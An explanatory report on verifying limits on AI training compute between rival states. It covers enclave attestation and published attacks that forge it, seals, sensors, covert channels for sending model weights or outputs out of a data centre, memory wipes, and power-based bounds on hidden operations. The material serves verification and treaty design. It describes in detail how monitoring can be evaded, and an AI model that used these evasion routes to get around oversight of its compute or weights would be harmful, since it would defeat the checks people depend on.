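A valid signature proves that somebody with a key certified by the manufacturer signed the report after the verifier chose the random number. The verifier needs several more assumptions to conclude that the chip ran the agreed program and that the readings are true.

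*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the manufacturer's technology, says a customer has to trust that AMD put no back door in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe, that its security firmware has no exploitable flaw, and that its key service issues authentic certificates. The primer adds that attestation identifies the code that was loaded but doesn't show that the code is correct.

The sensor also has to work properly, because the signature doesn't show that the reading matches the actual current. If the power sensor is on the circuit board, the developer can interfere with the circuit around it, and the chip will then put a valid signature on a wrong reading.

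The measurement may also leave something out. It has to include any settings that change what a program does, or an operator can change the program's behaviour without changing the hash. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits strongly emphasised this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's confidential system.

Gloria Z considers coverage a more serious gap. Each report describes a single virtual machine, and the developer could start another one next to it that runs a different model with no monitoring. Neither machine can detect the other. She estimates that if a developer hid 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 chips, the hidden share could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The same share would take more than 30 years to reach the 10²⁶ limit in the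 earlier example. Hiding this much capacity could therefore defeat a strict agreement, though it would hardly matter under a loose one.

All these assurances also depend on the signing key staying secret. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to the machine can extract such a key cheaply.

### Physical attacks on server memory

A server's main processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, and confidential computing encrypts the data that passes between the processor and those modules. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or redirect that traffic. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

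| Attack | Equipment cost | Hardware | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Secrecy of the signing key; forged SGX reports passed Intel's checks |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers | Secrecy of protected memory, and protection against changes to it |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys and of signing keys inside AMD's protected machines |
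| Fabricked, 2026 | None (software only) | AMD servers | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory; attackers could forge reports |
| Attack on EPYC Milan, 2026 | None (software only) | One generation of AMD servers | Secrecy of the seed for the chip's attestation keys |

The interposer attacks exploit a compromise the manufacturers made for speed and scale. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An observer who can't decrypt the text can still see when a value repeats. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used such repetitions to recover an Intel attestation key. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up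 to a terabyte.

The stolen key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's system classed as trusted. The team could use it to sign any report on any computer. One of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer whose company builds on this technology. According to the post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes and WireTap takes under 45.

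The same attack undermined Nvidia's guarantee, although Chuang and colleagues didn't need to break the Nvidia chip. They presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran their work with no protection. A developer that could do this could probably send a verifier signed telemetry about work that never took place.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities, though it noted that an integrity mode on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the DDR5 attack, left the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations,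 and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from members of the Battering RAM team.

Nvidia's position is less clear. Its white paper, which was published two months before TEE.fail, lists protection against interposers on memory connections as a goal but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Nvidia also relies on Intel and AMD to protect a server's main memory, so a weakness in their encryption also weakens Nvidia's product.

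Machines already in service will remain exposed. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption on current processors. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM team had also ruled out a software or firmware fix, and KU Leuven, where part of the team works, described the weakness as one in the underlying hardware. AMD does sometimes fix problems it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes firmware updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack, where an update was possible.

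The two attacks from 2026 don't require anyone to touch the machine. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, presented in a USENIX Security 2026 paper, exploits the way AMD processors set up their internal connections at start-up and works every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed behind their attestation keys. Manufacturers can often patch software flaws, and a verifier can then refuse reports from machines with old firmware. But an update is unlikely to help once a seed has leaked, because the seed is fused into the silicon.

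### Why the owner is a harder opponent than a hacker

Confidential computing was reasonable for its intended customers. A bank that rents servers wants protection from other tenants and from the cloud company's system administrators. It can leave physical security to the cloud company, which would lose a lot of business if its staff stole from customers. The engineer's post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at a Google data centre. It also calls an interposer attack "loud", because somebody has to get the device past the guards, install it and retrieve the data, and each step involves people who might talk.

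In an inspection between rivals, the developer employs the guards, so its engineers can practise on spare servers, ruin some of them and take as long as they need. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine chip, one stolen key may be enough to fake reports for an entire data centre. An agreement could make this harder by registering every machine's key, so that the developer would have to extract a key from each server it wanted to lie about. But at 15 minutes per server, one team working around the clock could extract the keys from all 3,750 servers in about 39 days.

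Current remedies mostly rely on the host to vouch for the hardware. *TEE Anchor* proposes an endorsement from the organisation that runs the machine, and Intel has published a format in which an operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Chuang and colleagues note that some users have begun to accept only machines in known, secure locations. These remedies would work when a developer rents its chips from a cloud company the verifier trusts, but not when the host is the party under inspection or belongs to the same alliance as that party.

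A developer that fears exposure may still hesitate to tamper, because opening thousands of servers is difficult to hide from cameras or tamper-evident seals, and a single technician could reveal the scheme. But this protection comes from the verifier's presence in the building, not from the signature on a report.

### Building the verifier's agent into the chip

Some researchers would prefer to design hardware with this opponent in mind from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip and all its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this second chip. The researchers see the device as a substitute for a trusted third party, which rival states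 have been unable to agree on.

The design addresses several of the weaknesses above. The memory is inside the enclosure, which leaves no exposed slot for an interposer. The guarantee processor handles all the chip's traffic, so a second, unmonitored virtual machine on that chip would be much harder to hide. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a self-contained circuit wipes the signing key, and it could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

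Petrie and colleagues also want to limit leakage. The processors would combine their records and release only a general statement, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. Every part of the design would be open to inspection, and all parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain was monitored. If the parties wished, the processors could also enforce rules set by the chip's owner or a group of states. The processors might also have to disable the AI chip unless they installed an update about every three months.

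The authors are confident that some version is feasible, and they think demand for better protection of model weights, together with US export controls, could fund much of the development. But they admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

The most immediate objection is the time it would take to introduce the enclosure. The guarantee applies only to chips that have it, and manufacturers would have to design, test and produce those chips in large numbers. Chips already in data centres would need some other form of monitoring for as long as they remained useful.

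It is also far from certain that the enclosure would resist tampering. Petrie and colleagues require it to withstand even highly motivated states, and it has to do so while letting out the heat of a powerful chip and letting in power and data cables. A sensitive alarm could also go off by accident. If one enclosure in a thousand accidentally wiped its key each year, the company with 30,000 chips would report 30 failures a year, and the verifier would have to decide whether they were accidents or failed attempts at tampering.

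### The supply chain and the fear of back doors

Even a perfect enclosure can't prevent tampering that happened when the chip was made. A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip's circuits that does nothing until it receives a particular signal. It might then reveal the signing key or make the chip undercount its operations.

Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a well-made trojan. If the trigger is one particular 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need around 10²² years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Inspectors could cut chips open and compare the circuits with the published design. This destroys the chips, so they could check only a sample, and they would be looking for a small change among billions of components. The guarantee processor could be much simpler than the AI chip beside it, which should make the comparison easier.

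A dishonest manufacturer may not need a trojan. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese verifier would have to trust that none of them had kept copies of the keys and that the US government couldn't use the law to obtain them. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records that the recipient usually can't tell anyone about, according to the engineer's post. Its author suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for every processor they ship, but calls this speculative.

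Purpose-built hardware could also worry the developer. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper alarm separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But if a chip stops working without regular updates, a government that can withhold them can shut down a rival's data centres. Requiring several states to approve each update would stop any one state from inserting a back door alone. It might also let any one of them shut down the chips by blocking an update, unless the chips keep running when the states disagree.

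Dividing control may also be the best available protection against forged reports. Gloria Z suggests using several parties' keys. A report might need a signature from a component made in each country, so a forger would have to obtain both. She also mentions physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that derive a secret identifying the chip from tiny random differences in its manufacture. The manufacturer would not have to choose and install the secret, but the verifier would still have to trust that the factory built the circuit as designed.

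### How far MIRI's researchers would trust enclaves

Gloria Z wrote her assessment as a fellow at MIRI, which does not necessarily share her conclusions. She judges today's enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" in a treaty setting, but she thinks years of attack and repair could fix most of their security flaws and doesn't regard those flaws as a fundamental limitation. There are known ways to provide open chip designs and software that anyone can rebuild and compare, but they require effort and money. She sees no settled design for accounting for all the computation at a site, and her biggest question is who should create and certify the keys.

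She is optimistic largely because of commercial demand. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves to process customers' AI requests privately, and a verifier could build on the same technology. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, some of which are now used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But she acknowledges that a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state. Intel and AMD's responses to TEE.fail, an attack that costs less than $1,000, support her point, since both declined to extend their guarantees to cover it.

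Cankaya, also at MIRI, is more cautious. His rule against relying on foreign-made processors excludes nearly all current enclaves for at least one party to a US–China agreement, so he tries to design a verification system that doesn't need a chip both governments trust, instead of waiting for one.

The case for signed telemetry is stronger inside one country. A national regulator can prosecute a company that tampers with its servers, and the company is less likely to have the chip maker's help in doing so. Between rival states, signed readings would mainly make cheating more work, because the developer would have to forge them and make them agree with the verifier's own measurements.

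## External sensors, seals and the routes around them

A verifier that does not trust a chip's measurements of itself can install its own sensor, such as one clamped around a power cable. The readings then pass only through electronics that the verifier built, and the sensor signs them with a key the developer has never held. The developer therefore gains nothing by replacing a driver or extracting a key from an Intel processor. But the sensor is in the developer's building, where staff could move it to another cable, interfere with the circuit it measures or cut off its power.

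The developer takes a risk too, because it has to attach a rival's device to its own machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet one simple, open design, and that the developer scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The developer could also cap how much data each device sends out. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it hard for the verifier to sabotage many of them at once.

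### One meter or thousands of sensors

The verifier could install anything from a single meter where electricity enters the site to a sensor on every chip. The table compares the options for the company with 30,000 H100s, assuming eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack.

| Position | Instruments | Access needed | What the readings could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's electricity supply | 1 | None to the server rooms | Total power use, including cooling |
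| Each rack | About 940 | Power supply of every rack | Which racks are busy, and when |
| Each chip | 30,000 | Inside of all 3,750 servers | Phases of the work on each chip, and possibly parts of the model's architecture |

A site meter is the cheapest and least intrusive choice, but its readings are coarse. If its error is 1%, the verifier can't tell whether 300 of the company's chips are working or idle. Cooling adds to the uncertainty, because pumps and fans use more power on a hot day.

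Putting sensors on every chip would reduce the error, but could require making and installing millions of devices across the industry. Baker and colleagues mention one sensor per rack as an option for a verifier that can accept larger errors. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. An H100 costs about $30,000, so 1% is $300 per chip to cover sensors, seals, network taps and everything else, including labour. If a technician needed an hour per server, the company's site would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

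To limit both cost and leakage, a verifier might use only a site meter and a few detailed sensors that it moves between racks at random. But the developer could see where those sensors were and keep covert work away from them until they moved.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

A tamper-proof device prevents interference, or destroys what it protects before an intruder can reach it. The sealed enclosure described earlier, which wipes its signing key, is an attempt at this. A tamper-evident device only leaves a lasting sign of interference, so an inspector has to check it later. Cankaya thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future and may never come. He therefore uses seals as one layer and relies mainly on people, cameras and sensors that watch the site.

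A good seal is easy to check and very hard to copy. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests setting a device's electronics in transparent resin filled with reflective particles. The inspecting body records where the particles are, and anyone who cuts into the resin would have to put them all back in the same places to hide the cut. The seal can't expose anything hidden in the device before the resin set.

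Cameras cover the time between inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses tamper-evident cameras that its inspectors check on site. Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres, which already have security cameras. A camera can show somebody removing a container of uranium but can't show what a server is computing, so cameras in a data centre would mainly show whether anyone had opened a server or touched the verifier's equipment.

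Cankaya proposes that guards and cameras continuously watch the perimeter, the cabling of the verifier's instruments, everyone who enters, and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check only random samples of the instruments and seals. The inspectors are also a risk to the developer. In nuclear arms control, host-country representatives accompany inspectors throughout, and Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another.

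The value of a random inspection depends on how widespread the tampering is. If the developer has tampered with a share p of its machines, and inspectors check n of them and never overlook a fault, they find at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the company has tampered with 1% of its 3,750 servers, opening 300 of them would expose the tampering about 95% of the time. But opening a server may not reveal a device hidden inside an ordinary component, and a more thorough search could require destroying the hardware. MIRI values a modern rack at $4 million, so tearing down ten would cost up to $40 million. If 1% of racks contained a hidden device, tearing down ten would have less than a 10% chance of finding one. Inspectors could more cheaply X-ray a component to compare it with a known good one, and they could limit destruction to inexpensive parts that make good hiding places.

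The formula optimistically assumes that inspectors never overlook a fault. MIRI's survey does not settle whether even a destructive search would favour the inspector over the developer, but it predicts that the threat of one would deter some cheating.

### When the readings stop

Sensors can fail by themselves, or a developer can make them fail. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest the same presumption for AI, or a rule that makes the refusal itself a violation. Either works for an open refusal, but would be too harsh to apply to every sensor failure.

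A milder rule would count each gap as covert work at full speed until the developer shows otherwise. An hour without readings from any of the company's chips would then add 1.1 × 10²³ operations to its unexplained total. About nine such hours would be enough for a run at the strict 10²⁴ threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, while reaching 10²⁶ would take 39 days. (Both times would halve if the chips used 8-bit arithmetic.)

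This rule favours having many sensors. A broken sensor on one chip adds less than 10²⁰ operations a day. If 1% of the company's 30,000 sensors each failed for a week during the year, they would add only about 2 × 10²³. When a site's only meter fails, the verifier can no longer monitor any of the chips there. A cluster of failures would also be informative, because if ten sensors in one rack fail on the same day, the failures are very unlikely to be independent accidents, though a leaking pipe could explain them.

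A developer can also obstruct an inspection without refusing it. It might find a safety fault in the room the inspector has chosen, query her visa, schedule electrical repairs that cut power to her sensors, or say that a rack holds classified military work. Any of these reasons could be genuine. Even a short delay may be enough to hide evidence, because staff can delete files or remove a small device within minutes. An agreement could set a deadline for access in advance and count each hour past it as missing sensor readings. Sensors with their own batteries and storage could keep recording during a delay. Military secrecy is harder to deal with, since the developer may have good reason to keep inspectors out for months.

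### Work and data that bypass the instruments

Seals and guards don't help if the covert work happens somewhere else. Lucid Computing, a start-up that is building a test site for verification equipment, concedes in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* that it can't verify what happens on undeclared chips that lack the equipment.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and set up cameras to make sure they stay there. Since few companies make advanced AI chips, inspectors could also monitor new ones from the factory onwards. Baker and colleagues would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips until the chips are destroyed, but they note that some chips already in circulation may have no reliable record of where they went.

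A declared site can also have undeclared parts. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check that the building matches its plans and has no hidden rooms or pipes. Similar visits to a data centre could reveal a room for a second cluster and perhaps a power supply that bypasses the meter.

Even when every chip is in a known place, data may leave by a route the verifier doesn't monitor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes network taps meant to stop the results of undisclosed work from leaving through the tapped wires, but the developer could still try to send them out another way.

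### Covert exits from a data centre

Cankaya's own verification design fails if data can get around the taps, so he carried out MIRI's survey of these other routes in a three-week research sprint. He assumes the developer is a state that can hide transmitters inside its servers well enough that a trained inspector would miss them. The rates below come from published experiments or are his estimates.

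| Route | Rate, bits a second | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 at very close range; 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | Sheet-metal enclosure and jamming |
| Optical fibre | Millions, with the fibre as a vibration sensor (estimate) | Converting light to an electrical signal and back at the boundary; inspection |
| Ultrasound in air | 800,000 at 0.7 metres | Enclosure, jamming and inspection |
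| Vibration in solids | 17 million through 6 cm of steel | Air between racks and vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 million through layers of steel and water | A tank in which the water falls through open air |
| Power cables | At least several million | Filters and added electrical noise |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Grounding the water |
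| People carrying storage devices | Depends on the device | Guards, cameras and inspection |

The survey sets aside heat, magnetism and a few other routes that are very slow for physical reasons. In one experiment, a magnetic signal passed through a metal cage at only 40 bits a second. The survey also considers tunnels, and suggests putting a plate of tempered glass under each rack that would shatter if someone drilled into it from below.

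The radio figures matter most because that experiment used only ordinary computer memory, with no hidden transmitter. Software can also send about 1,000 bits a second through a power cable just by varying a processor's workload. MIRI therefore recommends dealing with radio and power cables first.

The defences try to limit the rate of leakage, and don't have to eliminate it. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest possible rate of any channel:

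C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Metal walls weaken the signal and jammers strengthen the noise. To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

Jamming could also hide the developer's signal from the verifier's own sensors. MIRI describes two ways to avoid this. The jammer can pause at unpredictable moments while the sensors take readings. Or it can run continuously while the sensors subtract the noise, since the verifier knows exactly what noise it generated. Engineers have used subtraction in ordinary radios to suppress noise about 8,000-fold.

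Power cables show why the verifier needs several layers. Commercial filters block high frequencies but let low ones through to avoid wasting power. MIRI calculates that the 64 power cables in a group of eight racks could still carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits a second in total at these low frequencies. Adding noise that the developer can't predict should reduce that to tens of bits a second per cable.

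With all the defences in place, MIRI expects that a verifier could limit leakage from each monitored group of racks to a few thousand bits a second. The parts for each group of eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. If the company's 30,000 chips were in racks like these, with 72 chips each, it would need about 52 groups and pay between $1.8 million and $7.8 million. Guards, inspections and teardowns would cost extra. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers make suitable power filters largely by hand and to order, so nobody knows what they would cost in bulk.

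The remaining leak would be too slow for most ways of moving a large model. At 5,000 bits a second, the file of 500 billion weights would take about 50 years to send. But if all 52 groups sent different parts at once, it would take about a year, unless the building's outer walls limited the combined rate further.

Text is harder to contain because it takes up so little space. At fewer than 18 bits per token, 5,000 bits a second could carry more than 20 million tokens a day. This assumes that a hidden transmitter reaches the theoretical maximum, which real devices never do, but a hundredth of that rate would still carry more than 200,000 tokens a day. So even if the defences worked as planned, they might not stop a developer from secretly asking a model inside the enclosure for help with something like a cyberattack and sending out the answer. Cankaya considers the use of approved models for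 forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect.

These figures are estimates for a system that Cankaya has not built. He expects governments would want a prototype, and a team paid to try to defeat it, before they relied on the design. Lucid Computing is preparing a similar test of different equipment, on two servers with eight H100s each. A government-funded research institute will plan the attacks, which include physical tampering and faked power readings, and the results will become public even if the equipment fails. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster has. It also reports that the engineering firm Amodo Design, in a review, rated the field's work on physical security and audits "not on track".

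### Challenging and wiping memory

A developer doing covert work has to store it somewhere, so a verifier can also test what is in the chips' memory. A memory challenge is a question about the data at a particular location, with a time limit for the answer. The verifier can use it to check that a declared model is where the developer says it is. It can also use it to wipe a machine, in three steps:

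1. The machine fills all its known memory with random data that the verifier can reproduce.
2. The verifier asks for the data at locations the developer can't predict.
3. It checks that each answer is correct and arrives in time.

Random data can't be compressed, so a developer that wants to keep a hidden model has to leave out some of the filling. If it leaves out 1%, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 random challenges. It might do better by storing the missing data on another server and fetching it when challenged, which is why the time limit matters. A server reads its own memory in roughly 70–200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) but takes about 1,000–2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another server. Cankaya estimates that random delays on a well-tuned connection are in the tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, too small to hide the difference.

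But as of June 2026, Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's this way. The device would have to sit very close to the server, because every switch in between could add delay. Until someone shows that it works, a verifier would have to disconnect the servers from one another during a wipe.

Amodo Design has tested the filling step. Sending random data to a full rack over an ordinary data-centre link would take two to three hours, so in Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* the machine generates the data itself from a short seed. This creates another way to cheat, since the developer could leave memory empty and calculate each answer on demand. To prevent this, the method builds each answer from a long chain of earlier results. The wipe is secure if

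q < γ

where q is the number of calculation steps a cheat can complete within the time limit and γ is the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing answer. Amodo Design's processor could complete 40,900 steps in the time allowed, so the engineers made each answer require at least 65,536.

Researchers first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with an attached disk. They then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and calculated that wiping a GB200 tray, a current Nvidia server with four AI chips, would take about 43 minutes. The tests allowed one millisecond per answer, 500 to 1,000 times as long as it takes to fetch data from another server, so they don't show that timing can reveal where the data is.

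Disks are much slower. The team's disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that rate, writing to all 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 tray would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might shorten this. Amodo Design also wants to study data centres that keep their storage outside the trays.

Wiping would be most useful combined with MIRI's defences against covert exits. If a developer can't keep a half-finished model through a wipe or send it out, a covert training run has to start again after each wipe. With weekly wipes, 30,000 H100s at full speed could put at most 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations into one run, less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ limit. Keeping runs below 10²⁴ operations would require a wipe about every nine hours. At 43 minutes each, these wipes would use about 7% of the developer's chip time, but wiping this often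 is practical only if the disks don't need wiping too.

Some memory will always go unwiped, because the machine needs a working operating system to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design expects to get this below one gigabyte per machine. But 30,000 chips would fill 7,500 GB200 trays, and a gigabyte left in each would add up to more than seven times the size of the weight file. The verifier would need some other way to check what that memory contains. Network switches also have memory, and the wipe would miss any disk that the developer hid inside a server, so inspectors would still have to open some of the machines.

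## How much hidden computation a power meter can miss

Suppose that every seal holds, nobody has moved a sensor, and the verifier's meter records each joule that enters the developer's chips. The verifier then knows how much energy the chips used, but the treaty limits how many operations they perform. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much covert work could be consistent with such a reading. They took their measurements on Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100.

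In the worst case calculated, the verifier can't rule out a hidden workload slightly larger than everything the chip could do in the same period at its declared precision. With more knowledge, the verifier could reduce the maximum hidden workload to about 6% of the chip's capacity, but nobody can yet obtain all of that knowledge.

### Operations executed and operations required

The required operation count of a training run is the number of operations needed for the mathematics of training, such as six per weight per token in the earlier rule of thumb. The executed count is the number the chips perform, which is often higher because developers have their chips repeat some calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a data centre that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

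The repetition comes from the way training uses memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing all of them takes a lot of space, so a developer can keep a few and recalculate the rest, which engineers call recomputation. In the version that *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes, the chips run the forward pass a second time just before the backward pass. This raises the count from six operations per weight per token to eight, an increase of a third. (Scher and Thiergart's example would take even more repetition.)

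More selective methods repeat far less computation. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), the chips training a trillion-weight model reached 56.3% of their peak speed counting only the required operations and 57.0% counting all executed operations, so the repeated work added only about 1%.

A power meter registers the energy of every executed operation, but a law may count only the necessary ones. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, leaves recomputation out of a model's training compute, so even a perfect count of executed operations would not give the verifier the number that the European threshold refers to. The guidelines also count all operations equally, whatever their number format, although a 32-bit operation uses many times as much energy as an 8-bit one.

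A dishonest developer could exploit the difference by claiming to use full recomputation but switching to a selective method. With full recomputation, the company's declared run of 6 × 10²⁵ required operations would execute 8 × 10²⁵, so the switch would let it perform nearly 2 × 10²⁵ covert operations without raising the executed total. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of executed to required operations. The tightest cap would ban recomputation, which would make training much less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues count only executed operations, so any covert operations hidden this way would add to the amounts they calculate.

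### From joules to operations

The obvious estimator subtracts the energy that the chip would have used anyway and divides the rest by the cost of one operation:

operations = (energy − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The overhead covers idle circuits, cooling and anything else that draws power without doing arithmetic.

Power readings give a fairly good estimate of an honest job's workload size. A forum post, *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, describes a test with 88 small training jobs on two V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The author calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the jobs and tested it on the rest. With power as the only input, the median error was 12.9%. Adding readings of memory activity and traffic between the chips made this simple estimator worse, but a small neural network that used all three signals reduced the error to 10.4%.

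The author then wrote training jobs designed to fool the estimator. The best strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. One person with two old chips did both the estimating and the evading in this test, so a state's engineers could probably do better.

The estimator is easy to fool because the energy per operation isn't a fixed property of the chip. Kimpson and colleagues start from a standard formula for the power that a circuit draws when it switches, which gives

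r = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

where r is the energy per operation, α the share of the circuitry that switches in each clock cycle, C the capacitance of the circuitry (how much charge it takes to switch it), N the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, and V the supply voltage. The developer can influence all four, and a power meter measures none of them separately.

| What the developer can change | Energy per operation, highest ÷ lowest |
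|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| The values the chip multiplies | 1.88 |
| Where the chip keeps those values: nearby or in its main memory | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage, which rises and falls with the clock speed | About 1.5 (an assumption) |

The values a chip multiplies affect its power draw because a circuit uses energy mainly when its bits change. Multiplying zeros over and over changes few bits, while alternating between opposite patterns changes nearly all of them. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that energy use depends more on how much a matrix's values change from one row or column to the next than on the values themselves. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an earlier A100 experiment in which a multiplication of random values drew 67% more power than one of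 the same size with fixed values, and ran about 4% slower.

Moving the data made little difference in Kimpson and colleagues' test because the chip did a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetched. They expect a larger effect in workloads that spend more time moving data.

### The largest workload that would pass

The verifier can know the energy per operation only to within a range. Kimpson and colleagues use such ranges to calculate the maximum amount of covert work that could go unnoticed.

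They first divide the energy on the meter into three parts:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_cov × C_cov + E₀

Here C_dec and C_cov are the numbers of declared and covert operations, r_dec and r_cov are the average energy per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the overhead. The verifier can measure only the total energy, E. Kimpson and colleagues assume that C_dec is known because some other method, such as re-execution, has confirmed that the declared work ran.

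The verifier also knows that a declared operation costs between r_low and r_high, and that the overhead lies between E_low and E_high. It can therefore object only if

E > r_high × C_dec + E_high

because an honest developer could have used any amount up to that. A low reading is never suspicious, since covert work only adds energy.

A cheating developer does the declared work as cheaply as possible and keeps the overhead low. It can then spend the difference on covert work:

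C_cov ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + (E_high − E_low)] ÷ r_cov

This limit is easier to use as a share of the chip's capacity. Let C_max be the number of operations that the chip could perform in the whole period, at full speed and in the declared number format. Let h be C_dec ÷ C_max, the share of that capacity which the declared work takes up. Dividing both sides by C_max gives an energy limit of

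s h + b

where s = (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_cov and b = (E_high − E_low) ÷ (r_cov × C_max). The number s says how many covert operations the developer can pay for out of the uncertainty about one declared operation. The number b says how much covert work the uncertainty about the overhead would pay for.

Covert work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the chip runs covert operations γ times as fast as declared ones, the most it can fit in is (1 − h)γ. Covert work has to stay within both limits, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

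β(h) = min[s h + b, (1 − h)γ]

The developer chooses h. Declaring more work gives it more energy to hide behind but less free time, so its best choice is the point where the two limits are equal. Setting s h + b equal to (1 − h)γ gives h* = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ), and at that point

β* = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

If b is larger than γ, energy never limits the developer, and β* equals γ. Monitoring for longer averages out random errors in a meter, but it doesn't shrink β*, because β* describes a deliberate choice that the developer can repeat every day.

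### The calculation for an A100

To use the formula, Kimpson and colleagues assumed the declared work ran in a 16-bit format, as most training does, and that the verifier had confirmed this. They assumed the covert work used 8-bit integers, the arithmetic that uses the least energy on an A100. Energies are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation, r_low to r_high | 1.10–2.19 pJ |
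| Energy per covert operation, r_cov | 0.51 pJ |
| Uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 watts |
| Peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second |
| Speed of covert work relative to declared work, γ | 2 |

The researchers found the energy range for declared work by multiplying matrices containing different values. To measure the energy used by covert work, they ran a fixed 16-bit job in a ten-second window, added varying amounts of 8-bit multiplication and recorded how much the total energy rose. Dividing the chip's total energy by its total operations would have overstated the energy used by covert work, because the chip draws some power even when idle. This idle power ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold card to 96.2 watts just after a heavy job, and they widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for measurement error.

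These values give

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² × 312 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

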